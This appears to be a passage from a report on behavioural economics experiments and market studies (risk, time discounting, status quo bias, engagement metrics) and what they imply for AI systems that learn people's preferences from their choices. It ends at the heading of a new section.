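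Participants who showed a stronger prospect-theory pattern in mirrors also tended to show a stronger one in lotteries (the correlation was 0.62). Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors, and only 14% as showing it in lotteries but not in mirrors. When he asked, 75% said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

The results hardly changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to explain them. He suggests that people avoid the effort of thinking a valuation through and settle for a rough approximation. With 113 university students and incentives five times as large, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both kinds of task. Among these students, it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong. In another version, participants stated a value directly instead of working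 down a list of choices. That change affected valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that valuations reflect a settled taste.

Oprea concludes that people's valuations of lotteries are an unreliable guide to their tastes for risk, though he doesn't claim that those tastes don't exist. He also concludes that policymakers shouldn't treat probability weighting and loss aversion as things people want.

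### Whether participants understood the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused participants. Simonsohn reports on Data Colada that 75% of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was close to its true value, while median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants valued some prospect above a strictly better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who made no comprehension errors, the figure was 12.4%.

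Some participants may have thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can imitate prospect theory. Suppose 80% of people value every mirror correctly and 20% click at random on a scale from $0 to $25, so that their answers average $12.50. The mean valuation is then $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50, while the medians are still $2.50 and $22.50. Judging by the means, people seem to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, although nobody does. Careless people would be careless with both mirrors and lotteries, which could produce the correlation between the two.

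In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) mainly answers that the result for the error-free group depends on using the median. That group's mean valuations of mirrors still depart from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries is about as strong as before. Roughly 75% of the departures are in that direction, whether or not the sample is restricted.

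Oprea also says that the questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Three of the questions could reveal whether participants mistook the mirror for a lottery, and only 10% gave answers suggesting this on all three. People who made more errors also departed further from average payouts in the real lotteries, where confusing a mirror with a lottery could not have had an effect. He takes the errors mainly as a sign of low effort, which is part of his own explanation.

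The reply makes it less likely that most participants mistook mirrors for lotteries, but it doesn't address random clicking. When the right answer is $2.50 on a scale that runs to $25, nine-tenths of the possible answers are too high, so careless answers would also tend to be too high. This matters less for a preference learner than for the dispute. Valuations that drift towards the middle of a scale are errors whether they come from a mental shortcut or from boredom, and a learner that treats them as true preferences will infer a fondness for long shots. The most important question for the learner is how much of the behaviour in clearer experiments, and outside the laboratory, has the same cause.

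Choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the results towards 50% and can't be mistaken for a preference. George Wu, who worked on the reanalysis, ran such an experiment with choices like $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. With lotteries, people took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but they showed no such difference with mirrors. Only about half took the 10% gamble, though, which doesn't fully fit prospect theory. In an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider, which Oprea cites, people made nearly identical two-option choices for mirrors and lotteries.

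### When riskless tasks look risky

Bernheim and colleagues give six possible reasons why people might behave alike in a risky task and its riskless counterpart. Three imply that the risky choices contain mistakes: people misunderstand both tasks in the same way, take the same shortcuts in both, or make the same calculation errors. The other three don't imply mistakes in the risky choices. People might wrongly believe that the riskless task involves risk. They might know that it doesn't but use their feelings about gambles as a shortcut. Or they might distrust their own arithmetic and prefer an amount they didn't have to calculate.

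To test which explanations hold, Bernheim and colleagues ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 people. In some conditions, participants filled in a table before each choice, listing the chance and payment for each colour of ticket in a bag. Someone who entered different payments for different colours in a riskless task had mistaken it for a risky one. In another experiment, which closely followed Oprea's format, half the participants saw repeated reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

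The table shows how often people chose the sure amount, or its equivalent in the riskless tasks. Someone who always chose the more valuable option would choose the sure option, or its equivalent, 50% of the time.

| Condition | Real lotteries | Riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the tasks after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Participants described each task before choosing | 74% | 55% |
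| — riskless tasks that they described as risky | | 71% |
| — all other riskless tasks | | 53% |
| Format close to Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same, with reminders that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

In the first condition, the riskless tasks seem to reproduce most of the aversion to risk. Once participants understand their options, little of that aversion remains in the riskless tasks, while their choices between real lotteries hardly change. With the reminders, people still picked the smaller amount in 27% of riskless tasks, but these errors were mostly random, so a learner could average them out.

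A second anomaly, the *common ratio effect*, showed a similar pattern. Many people prefer $23 for sure to an 80% chance of $30, but prefer a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. The second choice is the first with both chances cut to a fifth, which shouldn't affect a consistent person's preference. Cutting the chances reduced the share of safe choices by 17 percentage points in real lotteries and by 14 in the matching riskless tasks. When participants described each task first, the share fell by 15 points in the lotteries and 6 in the riskless tasks.

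Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's reply that comprehension errors mainly identify people who take shortcuts everywhere. If that were so, participants who made no errors should show weaker anomalies in real lotteries. Instead, they took the sure amount slightly more often than other participants (77% versus 71% in one experiment and 81% versus 75% in another). Comprehension errors also predicted later confusion about which tasks were risky, even though participants had received corrections. In an experiment that asked participants whether they had made calculations, 82% said they had in the riskless tasks but only 48% said so for the lotteries, so many seem to have approached the two kinds of task differently.

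This is the strongest evidence against treating mirrors as a measure of people's errors about risk, but the tasks involved no losses, so they don't test loss aversion or half of the fourfold pattern. Bernheim and colleagues also don't show that choices between lotteries are free of mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where they could identify mistakes, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table perfectly, and they expect this kind of check to miss even more mistakes in lotteries.

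Oprea adds that risk itself can make a problem harder to think about. He cites experiments by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. When the object was certain to be worth its average value, the share who overbid was 20 percentage points lower. So a person who values mirrors correctly and lotteries oddly may have a taste for particular gambles, or may be making a mistake that occurs only when there is risk.

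### Whether an error can also be a preference

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote in their 1979 paper that they "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the theory on general features of perception, such as people noticing changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels, so they would have expected the patterns to appear in riskless tasks.

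Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Economists commonly use it for whatever people's choices reveal, including errors, whereas Oprea uses it for what would be good for the people choosing. In the first sense, probability weighting can be a real feature of people's risk preferences even if it is irrational. Wakker says that readers who missed this difference took Oprea to have refuted the theory.

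A preference learner makes the same distinction when it separates a policy from a reward function. Wakker mentions a method he proposed with Bleichrodt and Pinto in 2001, which treats prospect theory as a description of people's errors and uses it to correct their choices. In the earlier lottery example, someone values a 1% chance of 1,000 at 50 because she weights the chance as if it were 5%. A learner given that weight can divide 50 by 0.05 to recover the 1,000, then multiply by the true 1% to get a corrected value of 10. This correction treats all of the extra weight as a mistake, as Wakker and Oprea do, but the results of Banki and colleagues and Bernheim and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of it is a taste.

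### Delays without the waiting

Enke and colleagues applied the same idea to time. They offered people $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid immediately, instead of $50 in 12 months. The correct value is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64. Someone who discounts a delayed payment by 4% a month has to do the same calculation, but here there is no wait to dislike and no temptation to take money sooner.

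About half of the 500 people in this experiment saw the delayed payments first, and the rest saw the shrinking payments first. The main comparison uses whichever type each person saw first. The delayed payments were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years, while the shrinking payments were real for a fifth of participants.

People discounted short delays very heavily and long delays much less per year, a pattern that economists describe as hyperbolic discounting. They valued the shrinking payments similarly, undervaluing those that shrank a few times and overvaluing those that shrank many times. Their apparent impatience declined 86% as strongly as it did with real delays. Valuations in matching problems, such as $40 in six months and $40 shrunk six times, were correlated at 0.34 after accounting for the length of the delay.

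This can look like present bias even when there is none. Suppose someone values a payment at 85% of its original amount after one round of shrinking and at 65% after 12, when the correct figures are 96% and 61%. Fitting the b-δ formula to these valuations means solving b × δ = 0.85 and b × δ¹² = 0.65, which gives δ = 0.976 and b = 0.87. Enke and colleagues fitted the formula to their participants' actual valuations of shrinking payments and got δ = 0.96 and b = 0.85. The δ is correct, but the b would normally count as strong evidence of present bias, even though every payment was immediate.

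A *front-end delay* design avoids the problem. The researcher moves both payments later by the same amount, as in the earlier choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. The interval between the payments stays the same, so someone who gives its length too little attention makes the same error both times, and any change in her choice must have another cause. Enke and colleagues found that apparent annual impatience was 4.2 percentage points lower when neither payment was immediate. With the same change in the shrinking task, it was 3.8 points higher, so the error can't explain the drop and may even hide some of it. But the drop was much smaller than the present bias they would have estimated from the shape of people's discounting.

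They also collected two other kinds of evidence, using new participants:

- They asked 645 people how sure they were of each valuation and repeated some of the questions. Among answers that were both confident and consistent, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as large as among the rest. A further 500 people, who could receive real food-delivery vouchers, showed a similar link with doubt and inconsistency.
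- They gave 302 people a time limit of 25 seconds and wrote either the payments or the delays as sums, so that $40 became (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12. The hyperbolic pattern became stronger, but the front-end delay effect did not.

The evidence from confidence is weaker than it looks. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in their choices between lotteries. For half of these choices, a top-rated reason was that the option they had picked was risky. For only 22%, a top-rated reason implied that they might have chosen badly. That share was 38% when the question followed wording that Enke and colleagues had used in other work. In the experiment on delays, participants were told to assume that payments were certain, which removes payment risk as a reason for doubt, but they could still have been unsure how much they would want the money in seven years.

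Some of the objections to Oprea's mirrors also apply to the comparison with shrinking payments. A payment of $50 is worth $48 after shrinking once and $1.62 after shrinking 84 times, while the list of answers ran from about $50 down to $2. Careless answers near the middle of that list would lower the first valuation and raise the second, which would again look like hyperbolic discounting. Participants seem less likely to have mistaken the task for a choice about time, since the screen described payments as shrunk and gave no dates, but Bernheim and colleagues tested only tasks about risk.

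The front-end delay result doesn't depend on settling these points. It also supports the earlier method of estimating b by comparing immediate choices with delayed ones. A learner that instead estimates b from how steeply someone discounts short and long delays is likely to mistake poor arithmetic for temptation.

Enke and colleagues suspect that one error causes many anomalies. When a decision takes some thought, people respond too little to the quantity that matters, whether it is a probability, a delay or the number of times a payment shrinks. If so, a learner that pools a person's choices about insurance, savings and loans would find the same weak response in each, and could infer that the person cares little about large differences in risk or time.

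### What a learner should record

Suppose a person will pay up to $5 for a 10% chance of $25, and up to $4.50 for the mirror, which is worth $2.50. The value a learner should record for the lottery depends on how it explains the two amounts she would pay. The table assumes an assistant can buy the lottery for her at $4.

| Explanation | Value to record | Buy at $4? |
|---|---|---|
| She values the mirror badly, but the $5 reflects her taste for gambles | $5.00 | Yes |
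| She thought the mirror was a lottery | $5.00, with no evidence of an error | Yes |
| The same error adds $2 to both valuations | $3.00 | No |
| All of her departure from the average payout is an error | $2.50 | No |

The third explanation leaves 50 cents that could be a taste for this kind of gamble or an extra error caused by risk. The learner could test the second explanation by reminding her that the mirror involves no risk. If she then lowers her valuation of the mirror to $2.50 but still offers $5 for the lottery, the main reason for subtracting anything from the $5 is gone. That wouldn't show that the $5 is a taste, because the lottery may be harder to value than the mirror. Until the learner has better evidence, it should keep considering several of these explanations and ask her before spending the $4.

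For choices over time, the learner should estimate a person's present bias from front-end delays and treat the extra curvature in her discounting as probably a mistake. It still has to decide whether to give more weight to the choice she makes in advance or the one she makes later. The task with shrinking payments can't answer that question, because nothing in it corresponds to the day when the money arrives.

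The experiments also can't show how far these errors extend to decisions outside the lab. Oprea's participants typically spent less than half an hour valuing boxes on nearly identical screens, for stakes of $25 or less. A correlation of 0.62 under those conditions is weak evidence that someone who overpays for a set of boxes will also buy too much insurance.

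## Surveys and market data on whether the same errors recur

A pooled prior absorbs an error only if the error recurs in many of the tasks behind it. If a machine pools one person's tasks, she must repeat the error from task to task, and if it pools many people's choices, most of them must err in the same direction. Even errors that each person repeats can cancel in a prior that covers several people, as when one person always buys too much insurance and her neighbour always buys too little. Surveys provide evidence on both kinds of recurrence, and records of pension and insurance choices show how strong status quo bias is when people's own money is at stake.

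### Seventeen biases in one survey

Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, measured 17 biases in a nationally representative panel of American adults. Participants answered about an hour of questions in late 2014 or early 2015, and the same questions again about three years later. Both rounds were completed by 845 people. Most questions were shortened versions of laboratory tasks. Participants received $10 for each half of a round, and all but one task used hypothetical payoffs.

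The biases cover present bias, inconsistent choices, attitudes to risk, overconfidence, errors about probability and compound interest, and limited attention and memory. The appendix to a companion paper, Stango and Zinman's *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable*, describes each question and reports the answers of the about 1,400 people who took the first round. The table shows the biases that can go in either direction.

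| Bias | Task | Usual direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, money | Divide tokens between an earlier and a later payment, starting today or in five weeks | 26% | 36% |
| Present bias, food | Choose a tasty or a healthy snack for now and for five weeks' time | 15% | 7% |
| Preference for certainty | Choose between two lotteries, and between a lottery and a sure amount | 77% | 23% |
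| Overconfidence | Guess how many of three maths questions you got right | 39% | 11% |
| Gambler's fallacy | Give the chance of a tenth head after nine in a row | 26% | 14% |
| Disbelief in the law of large numbers | Give the chance that 1,000 coin flips produce 481 to 519 heads (correct answer: 78%) | 87% | 13% |
| Underestimating compound interest | Work out what $200 becomes after two years at 10% (correct answer: $242) | 47% | 9% |

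A learner that pooled everyone's beliefs about coin flips would learn a large shared error, since the average answer was 42%. Pooling their choices about money would do much less harm. Slightly more people were future-biased than present-biased, most biases were small, and the median bias was zero. A prior built from these choices would therefore have roughly the right average for b, though it would still misjudge people with strong biases in either direction. Answers to the snack question leaned towards the present, but 78% of people showed no bias.

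The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases. Nobody showed all 17, and only about one person in twenty showed fewer than six. These counts treat any departure from the benchmark as a bias. In an earlier analysis of the first round, Stango, Yoong and Zinman (2017), in *The Quest for Parsimony in Behavioral Economics*, found that the median fell from nine to five when they counted only large departures.

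### Whether one bias predicts another

The 2017 analysis found little connection between the biases. Stango and colleagues compared 105 pairs and found only four positive correlations above 0.2. They concluded that researchers could usually study one bias at a time. Using both rounds of data, Stango and Zinman later put the average correlation at 0.13 across all pairs and 0.25 between biases in the same group, such as two kinds of overconfidence.

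Most of the difference probably comes from measurement error. A single answer to a short question is a noisy measure of a bias, and noise hides correlations. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself. In this panel, the typical bias in one round correlated at 0.33 with the same bias three years later. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.33, a true correlation of 0.25 appears as 0.08. With only one round, the researchers could not make this correction. With two, they could use a person's answers in each round to predict her answers in the other, which isolates the part that repeats. They also replaced the yes-or-no indicators of 2017 with each person's rank in the sample, which retains more information.

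In 2017, Stango and colleagues thought measurement error was unlikely to explain the weak correlations between biases. One reason was that some biases correlated with people's financial condition despite barely correlating with other biases, so the measures couldn't be pure noise. But noise weakens a correlation more when both measures are noisy. If finances are measured well and a bias has a correlation of 0.33 between repeat measurements, noise reduces the correlation between the bias and finances by about 40%, and the correlation between two such biases by about two-thirds. A bias can therefore predict people's savings and still seem unrelated to their other biases.

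The corrected figures assume that errors in the two rounds are unrelated, so misreading a question the same way both times counts as a bias. That is a real possibility, given how many people misunderstood the mirror experiments. Some estimates are also imprecise, and one corrected correlation is 1.06, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. The average correlation of 0.25 within groups includes two measures of inconsistency that use the same answers and correlate perfectly. Without that pair, the average is about 0.19.

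Even at face value, a correlation of 0.13 is small. Someone whose overall tendency to one bias is a standard deviation above average would, on average, be only 0.13 standard deviations above average on another. A machine that has measured a person's overconfidence can therefore predict very little about her present bias.

For a prior that pools one person's tasks, the most relevant correlations are between measures of the same error in different settings. Present bias about money and present bias about snacks had a correlation of 0.47, so a learner could reasonably use some of what it learned about one to predict the other. But underestimating interest on a loan and underestimating growth in savings had a correlation of −0.01, although both involve the same misunderstanding of compounding. Measuring a person's error about savings would therefore not help a learner correct for her error about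 borrowing.

Loss aversion is an exception to the general pattern, because people who showed more of it tended to show less of most other biases. Its correlation with *narrow bracketing* (treating connected decisions as if they were separate) was −0.40. Most biases were more common among people with low scores on tests of reasoning, numeracy and financial knowledge, but loss aversion was more common among those with high scores. This suggests that people don't refuse these gambles simply because they miscalculate, but it doesn't show that loss aversion is a preference, because able people can share a mistake too.

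These correlations cannot detect an error that everyone makes to the same degree. If all 845 people had underestimated compound interest by exactly $10, that error would not correlate with anything, because it would not vary between people. A prior built from their pooled choices would still include the whole error. The percentages in the table are therefore better evidence of errors shared across a population than the correlations are.

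### A few clusters, stable for years

When several measures tend to rise and fall together, *factor analysis* summarises them with a smaller number of underlying scores. The 2020 version of the study reduced 29 measures, including personality and cognitive skills, to eight factors, and Stango and Zinman acknowledged that choosing the number was "as much art as science". In the published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2023) reduced 20 measures of biases and preferences to four factors:

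- Beliefs, such as overconfidence and errors about probability.
- Decision quality, which reflects inconsistent or plainly inferior choices.
- Discounting.
- Attitudes to risk and uncertainty.

The first two factors are strongly correlated, and people with better cognitive skills tend to score lower on both. Stango and Zinman think this supports theories in which basic limits on thinking or attention produce several biases at once, much as Enke and colleagues suspect. *Econographics* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2023) reduced 21 behavioural measures from a separate survey to six components, which suggests a similar number of clusters. A learner would therefore lose a lot of information if it gave each person a single score for irrationality, but it would miss some real connections if it used 17 unrelated scores.

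The biases also last. In the companion paper on stability, Stango and Zinman (2020) counted each direction of a two-directional bias separately, for a total of 25 biases. The share of observations that showed a bias was 43% in the first round and 42% in the second. On average, 73% of people were classified the same way in both rounds, as either having a given bias or not. However, the two classifications would often match by chance. If 43% of people showed a bias at random in each round, 51% would be classified the same way twice. For a bias with a rate of 87%, it would be 77%.

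The rank correlations are more informative. They averaged 0.33 before correction and about 0.80 after it. The uncorrected figure is about the same as for standard measures of patience and risk aversion. If the corrected figure is right, a person who was unusually overconfident in 2014 was very likely to be unusually overconfident in 2017. More years of data therefore can't be relied on to average out that person's errors. Stability also can't be used to identify the person's preferences, because the errors may be just as stable.

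### Measures of risk attitude that disagree

If each person had one attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. The panel included two standard measures that aren't designed to detect any particular bias. In one, people rated their willingness to take financial risks on a 100-point scale. In the other, they chose between a safe salary and a riskier one that was higher on average. The correlation between the two was only 0.14, or 0.29 after correcting for measurement error. For comparison, the average corrected correlation between four tests of cognitive skill was 0.58.

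The three risk biases also showed little positive correlation with one another. Preference for certainty had a corrected correlation of −0.06 with loss aversion and −0.21 with *ambiguity aversion*, the tendency to avoid gambles whose odds are unknown. Loss aversion and ambiguity aversion correlated at 0.06. A general dislike of risk would make all three correlations positive.

One explanation is that people feel differently about different risks. Someone might accept an uncertain salary because she enjoys the work but keep her savings in cash. Another explanation is that the measures pick up beliefs as well as tastes. Stango and Zinman point out that people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks could reflect how they see the odds, or any of several biases. For example, someone who underestimates how investments grow may call herself cautious when she is only misinformed.

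A learner that pools a person's choices about jobs, savings and insurance would find large differences between them and so set a loose prior for the next task. It would mistake errors that appear only in some tasks for variety in her tastes.

### Defaults in pension saving

The panel did not measure status quo bias, but much of the evidence on it comes from markets, where people often have a default. In a well-known 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined the same firm that Goldin and Reck analysed. They found that participation jumped when the firm began enrolling new employees automatically, and that many of these employees kept the default contribution rate of 3% of pay and the default fund, which held low-risk, short-term investments. Few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination.

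A learner with records from only the later employees might infer that people in their twenties and thirties want to save 3% of their pay and avoid the stock market. If it pooled those records to advise workers at another firm, it would pass on the default as a preference. It could detect the error only by comparing employees who had faced different defaults.

More recent work has lowered estimates of how much automatic enrolment adds to saving in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, a 2024 working paper, James Choi and colleagues followed employees in nine pension plans. Many left their jobs, often before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Others opted out of scheduled increases in their contribution rate. Taking this into account, Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment raises the long-run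 saving rate by 0.6% of income, and that automatic increases add another 0.3%.

These results concern how much people end up saving, so they don't contradict the finding that defaults strongly affect enrolment. They suggest that the influence of a default fades when something forces people to act, such as a change of job. They also don't show what people want, because an employee who cashes in her pension may be undoing a default she never chose or giving in to present bias.

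### A health plan that no one should have kept

The cost of inertia is hard to estimate from pension records because the best contribution rate differs from person to person. It is easier to estimate in health insurance, where a researcher can work out roughly what each plan would cost a family. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), the economist Benjamin Handel used an unusual change at a large American firm to estimate this cost. The working-paper version, *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (2011), gives the fullest account of the numbers.

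In one year between 2004 and 2009, the firm replaced its health plans and required all employees to choose one of five options, with no default. It sent repeated letters and emails to make sure they chose. The same options remained in later years, but employees who did nothing stayed in their current plan. Premiums changed considerably, so many employees would have gained by switching.

Handel separates inertia from lasting tastes by comparing the same people's choices with and without a default. A family that likes a plan for its own sake should choose it either way, but a family that stays only because the plan is the default should behave differently when it has to choose.

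A simpler comparison also points to inertia. Employees who joined the firm in later years had no current plan, and their choices reflected the new prices. Similar employees who had joined earlier chose very differently, in line with the old prices. People's taste in health insurance is unlikely to depend on the year they were hired.

The other comparison involves a plan that became *dominated*, meaning that another plan was better whatever happened to the family's health. For example, if a plan costs $1,000 a year more than its rival and its extra cover can never save a family more than $250, the family loses at least $750 by keeping it. For certain groups at Handel's firm, changes in premiums made one of the plans dominated, and most of the employees affected stayed in it.

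Handel then estimated a model of each family's likely medical costs, attitude to risk and inertia. For the average family, inertia was worth $2,032, about 45% of a typical employee's total spending on premiums and medical bills. The figure was $751 higher for employees who covered a dependent than for single employees, and $551 lower for employees who had signed up for a special account for medical expenses, perhaps because they paid more attention to their benefits.

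### What a naive learner would make of it

Suppose another plan would suit a family as well as its current one and cost $2,032 less a year. With average inertia, the family is as likely to stay as to switch. A learner with no term for inertia would infer from these even odds that the family values the two plans equally after accounting for price, and therefore that something about the current plan is worth an extra $2,032 a year to the family.

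How the learner explains a family's decision to keep its current insurance plan depends on which features the learner can observe. If the current plan has a different insurer from the alternatives, the learner may infer loyalty to the brand. If the plan has a lower deductible, the learner may infer a strong dislike of risk, and a prior that pools insurance with other tasks could then carry that inference into advice about savings or careers. When the family moves to another state and has no current plan, the learner would choose a plan with the features it credited even if that plan cost up to $2,032 more.

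People's choices of the dominated plan could reveal the learner's mistake. No dislike of risk can justify paying $1,000 for cover that saves at most $250, so a model that includes only money and risk would fit those choices badly. But if the model also allows people to like a plan for unexplained reasons, as many models of consumer choice do, it can treat the inertia as a preference and still fit the choices well.

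Some of the $2,032 might reflect the time that switching takes, but at $50 an hour, the full amount would pay for about 40 hours of comparing plans and filling in forms. Handel leaves open how much of the inertia is a real cost, and calculates the effects of reducing it under assumptions that range from all of it to none.

He also finds that helping everyone choose better could make them worse off as a group. If the firm reduced inertia by three-quarters and premiums stayed the same, employees would gain the equivalent of 5.2% of their premiums. But healthier employees would tend to leave the most generous plan, which would raise its average costs and therefore its premium. Once premiums adjusted, employees would lose 7.7% overall. An assistant that corrected one family's inertia would not affect prices, but one that corrected it for millions of families would, and it couldn't learn about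 this effect from any single family's choices.

### Splitting inertia into its parts

People who buy plans through California's health insurance marketplace, mainly those without cover through an employer, show much the same inertia. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) examined the marketplace's records from 2014 to 2018 and found that nearly 80% of people who renewed their cover kept the same plan. The researchers could separate inertia from taste because everyone had made at least one choice without an existing plan to keep, and some had to choose again when their plan closed. They estimated that, for the average consumer, inertia was equivalent to a switching cost of $2,324, or about 44% of the average premium. The estimate was about $1,500 for adults under 35 and about $3,700 for those over 55.

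A single figure like this doesn't show why people stay. In *Sources of Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market*, Drake, Ryan and Dowd used records from the same marketplace to separate three reasons for staying: people don't look at the alternatives, switching is a hassle, or they want to keep their doctors. The raw data can't separate these reasons, because people who pay no attention and people devoted to their plan both renew it every year.

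Drake and colleagues used a California rule to separate the wish to keep a doctor from other reasons for staying with a plan. The rule requires insurers to offer several plans, with different levels of cover, for each network of doctors and hospitals, so a household can switch to a cheaper plan and keep all its doctors. If the wish to keep a doctor were the main reason for staying, households would switch freely between plans with the same network. Many new customers also joined each year, and their choices showed what people picked when they had no plan to keep.

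The study measured inattention in two ways. The first assumes that a change in the premium of a household's current plan affects the household's choice only by prompting it to look at the alternatives. This is an exclusion restriction like those economists use to estimate discount factors. The second uses the marketplace's records of who actively selected a plan and who let it renew automatically. The two methods gave very similar results, but each has a weakness. A higher premium might also make the current plan less appealing, which the first method rules out. With the second, a household that let its plan renew might have studied all the plans and decided that its own was best.

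Drake and colleagues' model predicts that 81% of returning households would keep their plan under current conditions, but only 25% would if inattention and hassle both disappeared. Removing just one would lower the figure by only about 20 percentage points, because a simple form doesn't help people who never look at it, and people who look may still be put off by a complicated one. Wanting to keep a doctor played a small part. They estimated that inattention and hassle together cost the average returning household $1,790 a year, with inattention accounting for most of the loss.

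A learner should treat the three reasons differently:

| Reason for staying | What a learner should do with it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Leave it out of the reward function |
| Hassle | Count the time and effort once, when the household switches |
| Wish to keep a doctor | Treat it as a preference and apply it to every plan |

Hassle is the hardest to classify because it includes both the time paperwork takes and the dread of it, which a household might prefer to ignore. Even if all of the hassle is real, a learner would be wrong to treat it as a liking for the plan, because the household would face the hassle only once but the liking would count every year. An assistant that can fill in the forms itself removes most of the hassle, so it should give hassle little weight when it chooses a plan.

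Saltzman and colleagues found that eliminating inertia would raise overall welfare as long as no more than 80% of it was a true cost of switching. Eliminating inertia would also lower average premiums by 13.2%, because insurers could no longer count on customers to stay. Handel found the opposite, and Saltzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the California market, where a few insurers dominate, so there is more to gain from competition, and where regulators compensate insurers that attract sicker customers.

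### Learning from clicks and viewing time

Online platforms are closer to the machines this report is mainly about, because they learn from behaviour and act on it immediately. Many use clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want. In a paper first presented in 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off, but which can observe only how much they use it.

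Each user in the model has an impulsive side, which continues whenever the next item is tempting, and a reflective side, which weighs the item against other uses of her time. Suppose a woman opens an app to read a message from a friend, which is worth 5 to her. A series of short videos follows. On reflection, each is worth 0.6 less to her than the time it takes. She watches the first, and after each video, the next one tempts her to continue with probability p. Otherwise her reflective side decides, and she stops. On average she watches 1/(1 − p) videos.

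| Chance that the next video tempts her | Average videos per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.0 |

A platform that judges by viewing time will rate the third version five times as highly as the first. If she realises what is happening, she will then delete the app, and her viewing time will drop from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their full model can produce this pattern of use rising steadily until people suddenly quit.

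A longer visit can be a better one. If each video were worth more to her than the time it took, her reflective side would also choose to keep watching. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement helps users depends on which features of the content produced it. The platform can't determine this from viewing time alone, even if it runs more experiments on viewing time.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated how much app use is impulsive, using an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants who could set daily limits on their future use of social media and other popular apps cut that use by about 16%. This suggests self-control problems, because people without them would have little reason to set limits. Others were paid to use the apps less, and their use stayed lower after the payments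 ended, which suggests that habit also plays a part. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps in future.

Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If someone spends 100 minutes a day on these apps, a learner that treats viewing time as a preference would count 31 minutes the person would rather have spent on something else. The estimate assumes that what people want in advance should take priority. The share could also differ for other people and years, because the participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home.

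In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual posts, comparing those the ranking algorithm selected for them in early 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which favoured posts predicted to get engagement, showed users more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them fewer posts from the other side of politics. Stated preferences may therefore also contain a shared error if, on reflection, people would want to hear from those who disagree with them.

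### Errors that remain in the comparison

These studies show that inertia is common in several markets and that impulsive use is common online, but not whether the same people are affected each time. The pension, insurance and social media records cover different people, and Stango and Zinman's panel, which follows the same people across many tasks, relies on survey questions. A learner that pools data across a population therefore has good reason to predict status quo bias in a new market, but one that has observed a particular woman ignoring her pension has much less reason to predict that she also ignores her health insurance.

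Each estimate also depends on a comparison that the researchers treat as free of the error, such as a year without a default, a limit set in advance or a rating of a post. As with Goldin and Reck's consistent choosers, an error on both sides of the comparison stays in the estimate of what people want. Handel, for example, assumes in his model that families correctly predict their medical costs. If families overestimated their chance of a serious illness, they would have chosen too much cover both with and without a default, and Handel would have attributed the extra cover to a dislike of risk. Making people choose doesn't guarantee that they choose well. Handel cites research by Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber which found that older Americans make systematic errors when they choose prescription-drug plans.

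## Simulated demonstrators with known biases

In a simulation, the researcher writes the demonstrator's reward function and planner, generates behaviour from them, and shows the learner only the behaviour. The researcher can then compare the inferred rewards with the true ones, whereas market studies have to estimate what people want before they can measure how far an error takes them from it. Chan and colleagues explain that experiments on people can't easily replace simulations, because volunteers' reports of their own rewards might be biased too, and researchers with a wrong theory of those biases would never find out.

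A simulated demonstrator has only the biases that someone thought to program. Simulations can therefore show whether a method corrects a given error under good conditions, but not how often people make that error.

### Doughnuts and a vegetarian café

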